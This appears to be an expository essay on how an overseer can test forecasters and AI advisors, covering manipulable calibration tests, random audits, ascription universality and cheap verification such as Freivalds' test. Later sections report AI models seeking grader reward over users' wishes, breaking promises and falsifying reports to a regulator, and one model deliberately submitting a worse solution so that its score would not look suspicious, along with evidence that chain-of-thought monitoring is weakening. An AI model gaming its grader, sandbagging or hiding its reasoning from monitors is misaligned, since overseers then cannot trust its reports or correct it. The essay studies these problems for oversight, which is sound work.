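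Without the restriction, Bob can announce much stranger opinions. Suppose he is certain that the coin will land tails someday but, for any day Alice names, is also certain that it will have landed only heads until then. Countable additivity rules this out, because Bob gives each day zero chance of bringing the first tail, and these zeros cannot add up to one. Savage's axioms allow it. Someone who honestly held this opinion would expect heads for as long as Alice watched, so a test that passes honest experts must pass this opinion if she sees only heads. Every other sequence has a similar opinion that passes if that sequence occurs. The minimax argument then gives Bob a way to choose an opinion at random that will probably pass.

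Such opinions also fail to merge. Suppose Carol agrees with Bob about the heads but is sure that the toss after the first tail will be heads, while Bob thinks heads and tails are equally likely. Whatever day they name, both expect heads, so neither expects to see evidence that could settle their disagreement.

Pomatto and colleagues conclude that Alice can discredit strategic experts only within a framework in which data bring Bayesians with compatible opinions into agreement. This is slightly too strong, because the theorems compare just two sets of opinions. Alice could permit some opinions that lack the Blackwell-Dubins property and still use the run-of-heads test, as long as those opinions gave long runs of heads a vanishing probability.

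Alice also can't use the result to tell in which everyday subjects she can test experts. Every countably additive opinion has the property, and nearly all the models that forecasters use, whether for rain or elections, are countably additive.

A non-manipulable test can still be bad at catching bluffers, since the outcomes that would expose Bob may be extremely unlikely. If the coin is fair and he announces a 90% chance of heads, the run-of-heads test will reject him only if the first 29 tosses are all heads, which has a probability of about one in 537 million. Alice could add a calibration test to catch this mistake, but Pomatto and colleagues prove that some weakness will remain. Under any reasonable definition of a "small" set of sequences, every test that gives honest experts some chance of passing lets some strategy pass for certain on a set that is not small.

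### Using the whole theory

The run-of-heads test works only because Bob is not allowed to assign positive probability to any single endless sequence. If he could announce that the coin will always land heads, he would pass whatever happened, because the test never rejects anyone for a tail. *A Nonmanipulable Test* removes this restriction and allows any countably additive theory. But Bob must submit his whole theory, with a forecast for every possible history, before any data arrive.

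Most familiar tests are prequential, meaning they use only the outcomes and the forecasts Bob makes along the way. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) explains that if Bob may announce any theory, he can manipulate every prequential test that passes honest experts, even with infinite data. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) concludes that a test bluffers cannot pass must use forecasts that depend on data not yet available.

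Their 2009 test begins with a list of endless sequences, such as all those that eventually become all zeros. Every finite history is the start of some sequence on the list. For each *k* and each position *i* on the list, Alice uses Bob's theory to find a point where he gives a probability of at most 1/2<sup>*k*+*i*</sup> to data that match the sequence up to that point and depart from it later. For each *k*, these probabilities add up to at most 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>. She rejects Bob if the data are not on the list but, for every *k*, match one of its sequences up to the point chosen for that *k*.

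An honest expert's risk of rejection is at most 1/2<sup>*k*</sup> for every *k*, so it is zero. Because Alice uses the same list for every theory, the sets of outcomes that lead her to reject different theories overlap so much that Bob, if he is bluffing, cannot avoid them all by choosing a theory at random.

An ignorant Bob is certain to fail on all sequences except a topologically small set, whatever random strategy he uses. This guarantee is limited because a topologically small set can be very probable. For example, the sequences in which the share of heads approaches one-half form a topologically small set, but a fair coin is practically certain to produce one of these sequences. Olszewski and Sandroni also note that, for any finite list of processes, Bob can choose a random strategy that is very likely to pass if a process on the list generates the data. They do not claim that their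 test would usually catch an ignorant expert, and they do not confidently recommend using it.

### Promising to pass fewer experts

So far, Alice has wanted to pass every honest expert, whatever the true process is. She can also use what she already knows about the process. Suppose she knows that a coin has a fixed bias, and Bob claims to know exactly what it is. After 1,000 tosses, she can estimate the bias to within about 3 percentage points. If she requires Bob's figure to fall within that margin of her estimate, a random guess has about a 6% chance of passing.

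The problem returns if honest experts may be uncertain about the bias. An expert might know, for example, that the coin came from a factory where half the coins land heads 30% of the time and the other half 70%. Such theories are exchangeable, meaning that the order of the outcomes does not affect their probability. Sandroni and Shmaya explain that with any finite amount of data, Bob can still manipulate every prequential test that passes honest experts. Since the order of the tosses carries no information, Alice can learn only from the number of heads, which has just 1,001 possible values in 1,000 tosses. She is in much the same position as when she tested Bob on a draw from 20 numbers.

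They then prove that Alice can avoid being manipulated if she has infinite data. She can learn the coin's exact bias from the long-run share of heads, and she can work out from Bob's forecasts exactly how likely he considered each bias at the start. She can then test those initial probabilities against the one actual bias, using a version of Olszewski and Sandroni's method. With finite data, she can still be unable to screen out bluffers, however precisely she estimates the bias.

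Sandroni and Shmaya also report that in 2010 Al-Najjar and co-authors constructed a non-manipulable test for a different class of theories, those that are learnable and sufficient for predictions. Roughly, such theories describe the world using parameters that can eventually be learned from the data, and someone who knew the parameters would gain little in the long run from past data. This test is not prequential, so it again requires forecasts for histories that never occur. Both approaches require Alice to know in advance that the truth belongs to the class.

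Alice may have a prior about the true process instead. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) shows that a test based on likelihoods can then distinguish informed from uninformed experts with high probability according to her prior. However, the test rejects informed experts when Alice would quickly learn the true probabilities on her own. *Mostly Calibrated* (Feinberg and Lambert, 2011) constructs a non-manipulable test based on calibration that also rejects informed experts under a topologically small set of true processes.

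A simple likelihood test shows why an overseer might accept this drawback. Alice passes Bob if his forecasts ever give the data 100 times the probability that hers do, which is a lead of 6.64 bits in log loss. Her own forecasts imply that an ignorant Bob who sees the same data has at most a 1% chance of ever passing, however he randomizes. If she always says 50%, an expert who knows that a coin lands heads 90% of the time will need about 13 tosses to pass. But if she initially gave this hypothesis a weight of 2%, the expert can never pass, because his lead cannot exceed 5.64 bits. An expert who knows that the coin is fair will also fail if Alice already forecasts 50%. In both cases, the test rejects someone who is right, but whose advice would soon improve her forecasts very little.

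### Setting experts against each other

A second expert can help even if Alice has no useful prior. Suppose the chance of rain is 90% on half of all days and 10% on the rest, in an order that Bob cannot predict. He can say 50% every day and be well calibrated. An informed rival will say 90% or 10%, depending on the day. When the rival says 90%, it will rain about 90% of the time rather than the 50% Bob forecast, which exposes his ignorance.

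Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose a test called cross-calibration, which compares each expert's forecasts with how often the event occurred, separately for each combination of forecasts the experts gave. They prove that an expert who knows the true probabilities will pass with probability one, whatever the other experts do. If an informed expert is present, an ignorant one will fail with probability one under all but a topologically small set of true processes. The experts must announce their forecasts simultaneously, because otherwise an ignorant expert could copy an informed one.

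*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that a simple test based on reputation can identify which of two experts is informed. The test takes a fixed finite time and needs no forecasts for histories that never occur. In the rain example, as with the biased coin, the data will favor the informed expert by about 100 to 1 after 13 days.

They also explain why a rival makes such a difference. When Bob is alone, a random choice between two sets of probabilities is equivalent to a third set. An equal chance of 90% and 10%, for instance, amounts to a 50% chance of rain, which Bob can safely announce. An informed rival knows which probability applies each day, so the rival's forecasts let Alice tell the 90% days from the 10% days.

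Comparing two experts does not establish that either is right. In an example from *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019), rain has a 50% chance each day, but one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. The first gains about 0.7 bits a day on the second, on average, and will soon look far better, although both are wrong. Kavaler and Smorodinsky show that only one ranking method, up to minor variations, meets three reasonable conditions, including equal treatment of the two experts. The resulting ranks are the weights an overseer would give two advisors in a pool if both started with equal weight.

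Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter test for cases where there may be no informed expert. Two ignorant experts have no chance of both passing it, except on a topologically small set of outcomes, but it will also fail some true experts. Two AI advisors with similar training might rarely disagree, which would leave Alice little to compare.

### Bluffs that are hard to compute

A minimax proof shows that a successful bluff exists, but not how to find one. Bob can easily fake calibration, but he may lack the computing power to beat every test. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) describe a test that Alice can run in time proportional to the length of the record. For a particular true process, an ignorant forecaster can fool this test only by solving computationally hard problems. The 2006 version of the paper shows that these problems are PSPACE-hard, meaning at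 least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

This protection depends on Bob's computational limits. PSPACE-hard problems are probably out of reach even for AI systems with vast computing power, at least in the worst case. But nobody has shown that the protection extends to the tests and processes an overseer would meet in practice, so an ordinary test, such as calibration on weather or share prices, may not be hard for an AI system to fool.

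### Recommendations that nobody follows

These tests assume that Alice sees the outcomes Bob forecasts. When an advisor recommends an action and the overseer does something else, nobody learns what the recommended action would have achieved. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies this problem with the example of a government that makes decisions and an opposition that proposes alternatives. One of them knows everything the other knows and more. The public sees what each side chose, but only the results of the government's choices, and has to work out which side is better informed. Each side cares only about being judged the better informed one.

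If the government and the opposition choose simultaneously, a test that adds up scores over time can identify which side is better informed. With two options, the government's score goes up by the payoff of its choice if the opposition chose the same option, and down by that payoff if the opposition chose the other. The government therefore tries to match the opposition, which tries to avoid a match.

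This gives the government a reason to make bad decisions. Suppose everyone knows that one option pays 9 and the other pays 1. The government risks losing much more of its score if it chooses the better option, so in equilibrium it chooses that option only 10% of the time. The public gets 1.8 on average instead of 9. Babichenko proves that with two options, no test of this kind can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more than half the payoff the government could achieve, and choosing at random also guarantees half.

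If one side hears the other's choice before making its own, no scoring test works in general. One does work when the choice is between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one, and the advisor speaks first, as many AI advisors do. This test scores the advisor only when the decision-maker takes the risk. The advisor gains points for recommending a risk that turns out better than the safe option or opposing one that turns out worse, and loses points otherwise. When the decision-maker goes first, even this test fails, because an advisor who knows that the risk would have turned out better cannot prove it if the decision-maker has chosen the safe option.

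The problem largely disappears if both sides must also forecast the payoff of the option the decision-maker takes. An advisor who doesn't yet know which option will be taken can give a forecast for each. The side with the smaller average squared error is then the better informed. This suggests that an overseer should ask an AI advisor to forecast the payoff of every option, including those it advises against. Each decision then produces evidence about the advisor, even when the overseer ignores its recommendation.

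### Forecasts for histories that never occurred

Tests that need a whole theory look impractical for human experts. A complete theory of rain over 30 days includes a forecast after every possible history, and no meteorologist could write down all of these forecasts, which number more than a billion. But if the developers of an AI system freeze its parameters and fix its random choices, an overseer can give it any history, real or invented, and record its forecast. The system then serves as a complete theory, and Alice can ask for whichever forecasts her test requires.

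The test works only if the system responds to an invented history as it would to a real one. It may respond differently if it recognizes that the history is invented, or if it normally uses other information, such as news reports, that the overseer would also have to invent.

Honest access to the advisor's whole theory gives Alice only limited help. Olszewski and Sandroni's result about deadlines applies to any test she uses, including tests that use forecasts for histories that never occurred. If she has to decide by a fixed date and allows any theory, an ignorant advisor can still be confident of passing. If she can wait indefinitely, she is still guaranteed only that some possible sequence of outcomes would expose a bluff.

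Invented histories also have no outcomes to score the forecasts against. They can still show whether an advisor's forecast of rain responds to a fall in air pressure, or whether its probabilities are consistent with one another. If it gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow, and a 50% chance of rain the day after if it does rain tomorrow, it should give a 30% chance of rain on both days. An advisor that gives a different number must be wrong somewhere, but an ignorant advisor with a consistent theory would pass this test.

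## From checked questions to unchecked ones

Passing every test shows only that an advisor was right about questions whose answers somebody found out. Overseers want its help with other questions too, so they have to infer from its record on the checked questions that it is also right about the unchecked ones.

### Ramanujan's intuition

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, mostly identities and equations, and was famous for flashes of insight that nobody could explain. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (Zhu, 2019) retells how he once answered a puzzle about house numbers with a formula that solved every puzzle of its kind. When the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis asked how he had done it, Ramanujan replied that he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction and then asked himself which one. Mathematicians have since proved nearly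 all of his claims.

Suppose a colleague has checked several hundred of these claims against proofs and found them all true, and Ramanujan now offers one that nobody can prove. The colleague cannot follow Ramanujan's reasoning, but can believe the new claim on the hypothesis that Ramanujan's intuition produces true statements. The record fits equally well with a second hypothesis, that it does so only in cases the colleague can check. Trusting Ramanujan is reasonable if the colleague considered the first hypothesis more probable to begin with.

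Ramanujan's success on the claims his contemporaries could check surely made his other claims more probable. Which claims they could prove depended on the techniques they happened to have, and it is hard to see why his intuition would have failed on exactly the claims those techniques could not prove. Later mathematicians also supplied some direct evidence by using better techniques to test claims that had been out of reach, most of which held up. An overseer gets the same kind of evidence whenever a question becomes checkable after the advisor has answered it, provided the advisor did not expect this to happen.

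The inference fails if the source gives true answers to earn trust that it means to exploit. A swindler may repay several small loans on time before asking for a large one. The lender's record of those repayments is accurate, but the swindler made them to set up the fraud. Such a source takes into account what others can check, which presumably had no influence on Ramanujan's intuition.

### What 10,000 successes leave unchanged

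An advisor that is right everywhere and one that is right only on checked questions would both get every checked question right, so no success can change the odds between the two hypotheses. If the overseer starts out thinking the first is 20 times as likely as the second, the odds are still 20 to 1 after 10,000 successes.

The overseer does learn a lot about ordinary mistakes from a long record. Suppose the overseer also considers a third hypothesis, that the advisor is right 99% of the time on every kind of question, and at first thinks this the most likely of the three.

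| Checked questions, all answered correctly | Right everywhere | Right only where checked | Right 99% of the time everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| 100 | 40% | 2% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 95.2% | 4.8% | practically 0 |

The spotless record nearly rules out the hypothesis of occasional mistakes, and the other two hypotheses gain its probability in proportion to what they had before. The record therefore makes a swindler almost five times as likely as before. Weighting a pool of advisors by their records has the same problem, since if two advisors differ only on unchecked questions, the ratio of their weights never changes.

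A 95% chance that the advisor is right everywhere would be enough for many purposes, but not for an overseer who gains 1 from a right answer and loses 100 from a betrayal. That overseer would expect to lose about 3.8 on each unchecked question, and more successes on checked questions would not reduce that loss.

So a lot depends on where the 20 to 1 comes from. One argument appeals to simplicity. "Gives true answers" is a shorter description than "gives true answers to the questions that these people can check", and a prior based on description length assigns a lower probability to the longer one. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to only 4.3 bits, and it would take far more than that to specify what mathematicians could prove in 1915. The argument is weaker for an AI system whose developers trained it by grading its answers. The checks were present throughout its training, so "gives answers that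 pass the checks" may be about as simple for it to learn as "gives true answers", and training rewards the two equally.

### Knowing what the advisor knows

An advisor that plans to exploit the overseer's trust has reasoning that its answers do not reveal. If the overseer knew everything the advisor knew that was relevant to the answer, the advisor could not exploit that trust. Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, gave a preliminary definition of this condition, which he called ascription universality.

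The definition compares an advisor with a review team, which may be a large group of people with AI assistance. The team's beliefs are whatever it says when asked. An advisor may be unable to answer or answer dishonestly, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of working out what it believes. For example, if a chess program makes a move, we can assume it is trying to win and infer what it expects to happen next. If a program outputs 1 for 113,327, and would have output 0 if the number were not prime, we can say it knows the number is prime.

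Let E stand for the overseer's own expectations, E<sub>R</sub> for the review team's and E<sub>A</sub> for the advisor's. The team dominates the advisor if, for every bounded quantity *X* and every sufficiently simple fact Φ about E<sub>R</sub> and E<sub>A</sub>,

E[*X* | Φ] = E[ E<sub>R</sub>[*X*] | Φ ]

The team dominates the advisor when the overseer would keep the team's estimate even after learning what the advisor thinks. Suppose the team puts the chance of a backdoor in a new computer design at 2%, while the advisor's internal workings suggest 90%. If the team dominates the advisor, the overseer will stay at 2%, because the team has already taken account of whatever the advisor based its figure on. If learning the advisor's figure would change the overseer's estimate, the advisor may know something the team has missed.

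This condition implies total trust in the team, since Φ can be the fact that the team's estimate of *X* is above some threshold. It is stronger than total trust because the overseer has to adopt the team's estimate exactly, as Reflection requires, so experts who doubt themselves cause the same problem here. Christiano acknowledges that the definition becomes tricky when *X* concerns the behavior of the team or the advisor.

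A method of review is ascription universal if it can be scaled up to dominate any advisor, however complex. Christiano hopes that the review will need only slightly more computing power than the advisor. *Nuances with ascription universality* describes the property as a way to formalize transparency or honesty, because a system that has it can say as much as anyone could learn by studying it in some other way.

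The advisor would still be useful with such a team, because the team only has to know the answer by the end of the review. During the review, it may use the advisor's workings as a hint, for instance by inspecting a neural network's internals and the data that shaped them.

Even a team that met the condition would not guarantee safety, because the condition concerns what the overseer expects, and an advisor may still get lucky with an assumption that the team considers silly. Two overseers may also disagree about whether the same team is good enough, because a team that lacks some fact an overseer knows cannot dominate anything from that overseer's point of view.

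### Whether any reviewer could do it

Christiano tests the idea on advisors that come from a search. A computer tries many programs, keeps one that predicted the answers to past questions well, and applies it to new ones. If that program works by deduction from a few axioms, the team can review it fairly easily. It can calculate how probable the past answers would be if the axioms were true, conclude that the axioms are probably true, and then follow each deduction. A program that simulates a room atom by atom is harder to review, because the team also has to work out which patterns of atoms correspond to the people in the room before it can learn what the simulation implies about them.

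An even harder case is reasoning that works when nobody can see why. In Christiano's example, a program fills in a large table of numbers to forecast whether the stock market will rise. It chooses the table that maximizes a certain quantity under some constraints, and reads its forecast off one entry. The forecasts have been good. The other entries look like estimates of related facts, but nobody has checked them. One explanation is that the procedure happens to forecast the market well. Another is that the table describes how the world works, in which case the other entries deserve trust too.

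The team faces the Ramanujan problem again, this time inside the advisor. Christiano hopes that a careful Bayesian would favor the second explanation when it is true, since it explains both why the table fits what we already know and why the forecasts succeed. He calls this discussion speculative. He is tentatively optimistic about advisors that have reasons for their methods, because a reviewer could learn those reasons. He is much more worried about opaque computations that "just work", a description that fits most large neural networks.

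Zhu doubts that the demand can be met even for an AI system that does mathematics as Ramanujan did. The reviewer in Zhu's title, HCH, is an imaginary person who answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can call on further copies. HCH must spell out all of its reasoning in words. Zhu accepts that such reasoning is enough to verify Ramanujan's results, as mathematicians have done, but sees no reason to think it could reproduce the intuitions behind them. As far as Zhu knows, no mathematician since Ramanujan has worked as he did.

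A reader replied that the reviewer would have to reverse-engineer the system and then reason in the same way, and that the work this takes might grow much faster than the work of running the system. The reviewer might even need new theory, such as a way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. A second reader suggested a weaker rule, under which the reviewer rejects any computation that it cannot understand with a fixed amount of work. That would be safer, but it would reject the advice that is hardest to get any other way.

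It is also hard to decide what an advisor believes. Another reader objected that no procedure can deduce this from outputs alone unless someone first specifies how the system falls short of perfect rationality. For example, a chess program that loses its queen may have misjudged the position, or it may be imitating a weak human player. Christiano responds by requiring the team to do at least as well as the advisor under every reasonable interpretation, but this doesn't settle which interpretations are reasonable.

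### Audits the advisor cannot foresee

An overseer who cannot know what the advisor knows can still keep it from telling which questions will be checked. After the advisor has answered all the questions, the overseer draws some at random and checks those answers thoroughly, however much effort that takes. If the advisor cannot predict the draw, it cannot choose to be right only on the questions that will be checked.

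An advisor that is wrong on 5% of questions has a 4.6% chance (0.95<sup>60</sup>) of passing 60 such audits. The overseer needs 299 audits to bring that chance below 5% if the advisor is wrong on 1% of questions, and 2,995 if it is wrong on 0.1%.

The earlier record of 10,000 successes left the odds at 20 to 1. Suppose the overseer again starts at 20 to 1, and the alternative to "right everywhere" is an advisor that gives false answers in 5% of its work. After 60 clean audits, the odds rise to about 430 to 1. An advisor that gave false answers to every question it did not expect anyone to check would probably fail the first audit.

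Audits can also make a check worthwhile when running it on every answer is not. In the earlier example about the payoff lost to checking, a check that used up 30 units of payoff was never worth running on every answer. An overseer who runs it on 60 answers out of 6,000 gives up an average of only 0.3 units per question. The argument that valuable advice cannot be checked is about single answers, and it leaves out what an overseer can learn about all the answers by running such a check on a few.

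This works only if every question can be checked, even if the check is expensive. Someone could in principle check the question about the driver's old brake pads by paying for a large randomized trial of mechanics. But when the hundred workers' product failed at its only launch, the question of whose part was at fault can't be checked if no investigation could establish the answer. Suppose a fifth of the overseer's questions are like that, and the advisor can recognize them. Sixty clean audits of the other questions would then not change the odds for that fifth.

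The checks must also be reliable. If the auditors miss half of the false answers they examine, the advisor that is wrong on 5% of questions will pass 60 audits with probability 0.22 instead of 0.046. If some falsehoods would convince any auditor, more audits will not expose them.

Audits offer little protection against a single well-chosen lie. If an overseer audits one answer in a hundred at random, the lie will go undetected 99 times out of 100, and even an audit that catches it may come after the overseer has acted on it. The overseer can audit high-stakes answers more often, but where one false answer would be disastrous, they have to check every answer before acting on it.

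### Learning when a convincing answer is true

Audits can also teach an overseer how far to trust their own impressions. For this, the overseer needs to consider only whether each answer seems right to them and whether it is true. The theorem on merging of opinions requires that the overseer not rule out anything the advisor considers possible. Meeting that requirement for the full text of the answers would take a suitable prior over everything the advisor might write. But the two features can combine in only four ways, and it is easy to choose a prior that gives weight to every possible set of frequencies for four combinations.

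Suppose the overseer notes an impression of each of 500 randomly chosen answers, and then pays to find out which of them are true.

| Overseer's impression | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems right | 361 | 19 | 380 |
| Seems wrong | 24 | 96 | 120 |

Of the 380 answers that seemed right, 361 (95%, give or take about 2 percentage points) were true. If the overseer had accepted every answer, only 77% would have been true. The calculation is the same even if the advisor writes far better and knows far more than the overseer. The overseer can do it by counting, without any theory of merging.

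The audited answers have to come from the advisor itself. Someone who misjudges only 1% of the ordinary human writing they read may misjudge far more answers from a system trained on human approval. The 95% figure is also valid only for questions like those in the audit. If the overseer audited questions about tax law, the figure doesn't apply to questions about drug interactions.

Acting on the figure can also make it wrong. The audit measures how closely seeming right tracks being true when nobody is trying to change either. Suppose the developers now train the advisor to give answers that seem right, and 60 of the 120 answers that used to seem wrong become convincing, 12 of them true and 48 false. Then 440 answers seem right, of which 373, or 85%, are true. An overseer who still relies on the old figure will meet three times as many false answers as expected. The correlation was real,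 but making an answer more convincing did not make it true. A fresh audit would reveal the change.

Other problems would remain even with frequent audits. An advisor can score well by saying things that are true but trivial, so the overseer may need to track usefulness as well, and each added feature multiplies the combinations to learn. The method also treats an answer as text that has no effects until somebody acts on it, but an advisor that runs experiments to find its answer changes the world before the overseer has read anything. Finally, no table of past answers can rule out the possibility that a deceptive advisor could behave well until it becomes more capable or sees an opportunity, and then change abruptly.

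### What training rewards

The plausibility of the hypothesis "right only where checked" depends partly on how the advisor was trained. Many AI systems go through reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often a program, scores the system's attempts and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a system reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking system behaves identically to one that follows the developers' intentions, so scoring more of their work cannot distinguish them.

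The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, got around this by changing what the model believed about the grader. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, and trained two copies of the model on them. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a compact way of building lists in computer code, while users preferred a longer one. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. If each copy then wrote code in the style its grader preferred, the model was putting the grader's preferences ahead of the users'.

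Both parts of this design matter. If the documents had described only the grader's preference, a model that wanted to help users might have inferred that users shared it. The model might also have recognized that it was being tested if the researchers had put the preferences in the prompt. In one transcript from an experiment that did put them there, a model reasoned that it should follow the users' wishes because graders would reward that.

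Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. The model's preferences changed much less when the documents instead set users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law against one another.

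They then tried the method on honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain tool, and then finds that it cannot finish the task without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, while the other had learned the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
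|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's honesty depended on its belief that the grader was rewarding honesty. An overseer who saw only the bottom right-hand figure might conclude that the late model was the more honest of the two, because it kept its promise 91% of the time, compared with 76% for the early one. In another test, the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator, and the gap was again small for the early model and large for the late one.

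The method has some independent support. Redwood Research had trained two models in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. In the model that learned better, the average gap in favor of the grader on one feature of coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the same model without that training. In the other model, the gap was 15 points with the training and 2 without it. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models, each to please a particular party. The method identified the right party each time on short programming tasks, but on the other three sets of tasks its results slightly favored the grader for the model that was supposed to please users.

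The main evidence comes from one training run, on mostly short and simple tasks, and from versions of the model that had not yet had safety training. Training on thousands of false documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The results show that reinforcement learning can push a model toward being right only where it is checked, but not how often this happens in released advisors. An overseer who relies on simplicity to justify odds of 20 to 1 is therefore leaving out relevant evidence.

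Reward-seeking should make unpredictable audits more effective. A reward-seeking system that believes any of its answers may be thoroughly checked has a reason to get them all right. Problems arise on questions that it knows nobody can check, or where the grader makes mistakes. A shorter account of the same work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), warns that with an imperfect grader such a model may pursue what looks correct over what is correct, and that even with a perfect grader it may go wrong where grading is absent or no longer influences it.

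### Reading the advisor's reasoning

Many AI systems write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer can use this reasoning as evidence even when no one knows the correct answer. For example, a passage about what the grader will accept suggests that the system may be trying to satisfy the grader rather than answer correctly. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on a preview of its Claude Mythos model, which had obtained a task's correct answers without authorization. The model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

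*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by a large group of AI researchers, called chain-of-thought monitoring promising but imperfect, since some misbehavior will go unnoticed. It also warned that the opportunity to monitor models this way might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

Models can act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. They also report that Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

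The opportunity does seem to be shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before their release and tracks how easily a monitor could catch them misbehaving. The monitor is often another AI system that reads the model's actions, its reasoning or both. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

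The less often an untrustworthy advisor writes something suspicious, the less an overseer can learn from transcripts that contain nothing suspicious. Suppose the odds are 20 to 1 that an advisor is right everywhere rather than only where it is checked. Suppose also that an advisor that is right only where checked writes something suspicious in 30% of its transcripts, independently each time, and that one that is right everywhere never does. By Bayes' rule, ten transcripts with nothing suspicious in them raise the odds to about 700 to 1. Even 10,000 correct answers to checked questions would leave the odds at 20 to 1, because both kinds of advisor would give them. If the untrustworthy advisor writes something suspicious in only 3% of its transcripts, the same ten transcripts raise the odds to just 27 to 1, and if it never does, the odds stay at 20 to 1.

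## Answers that can be checked without being found

Some answers take far less work to check than to find. This is the most serious objection to the argument that valuable advice cannot be checked. An overseer who can check the answer itself has much less need for evidence about the advisor, such as track records, audits and written reasoning. The difference between checking and finding is clearest in computing, where one can count the steps each takes.

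### Freivalds' test

Suppose an advisor multiplies two square tables of numbers (matrices), *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and reports the product *C*. Each of the million entries in the product is a sum of 1,000 multiplications, so the ordinary method takes a billion. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper check:

1. Toss a coin 1,000 times to make a random list *r* of zeros and ones.
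2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Reject *C* if the two results differ.

Multiplying a matrix of this size by a list takes a million multiplications, so the check takes three million. The two results always agree if *C* is correct and differ at least half the time if it is wrong. Suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the advisor reports 51 instead of 50.

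| Random list *r* | *A* times (*B* times *r*) | Reported *C* times *r* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

The same thing happens with larger matrices. If an entry in column *j* is wrong, changing the *j*th coin toss from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results in that entry's row by the size of the error, so the gap can't be zero for both values of the toss. After 20 independent rounds, a wrong answer has less than one chance in a million of passing, and the overseer has done 6% of the multiplications the ordinary method takes.

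Checking random entries would be much weaker. Working out one entry takes 1,000 multiplications, so three million multiplications would be enough to check 3,000 of the million entries, and the check would miss a single wrong entry 99.7% of the time.

The guarantee requires no prior about the advisor. It holds whether or not the advisor is honest, because its only probabilities come from the overseer's coin. The overseer must toss the coin after receiving *C*, since an advisor who knew *r* in advance could construct a wrong product that passes.

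### Certificates

For many problems, the advisor can supply extra information, called a certificate in complexity theory, that makes the answer easy to check. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

A certificate can help an overseer even when a long record of correct answers would not. In the earlier example about products of two large primes, an overseer who could not factor the numbers still had to guess the smaller prime's remainder after seeing thousands of answers. If the advisor also supplies the two primes, the overseer can multiply them to check that they give the original number, confirm with a quick test that they are prime, and calculate the remainder.

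For a problem in NP, a certificate (a short proof that can be checked quickly) is guaranteed to exist only when the answer is "yes". If the question is whether some delivery route through 200 towns is shorter than 5,000 kilometers, any route under that length proves that the answer is yes. Nobody knows a short certificate that would always work when the answer is no, and most complexity theorists expect that none exists. An overseer can therefore often verify that a plan is good without being able to verify that it is the best one, so the overseer should ask for a good plan when that is enough.

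Nobody has proved how much harder it is to find a solution than to check one. A standard test case is satisfiability, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that a logical formula comes out true. Computer scientists had long assumed that the worst-case time to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables. 杨 (2026) reports in the Chinese news article *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that an OpenAI system disproved this assumption, known as the exponential time hypothesis. If so, search is easier than most experts believed, although finding a solution may still be vastly harder than checking one.

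### Questioning a stronger prover

In the 1980s, computer scientists began to study what a weak verifier can learn by questioning a powerful prover that it does not trust. Suppose an advisor claims that two wines are different, but they taste the same to the overseer. The overseer tosses a coin to choose one, pours it out of the advisor's sight, and asks which it is. An advisor who can tell the wines apart will always be right, while one who can't has less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the overseer can be practically certain that the wines differ, despite still being unable to taste the difference.

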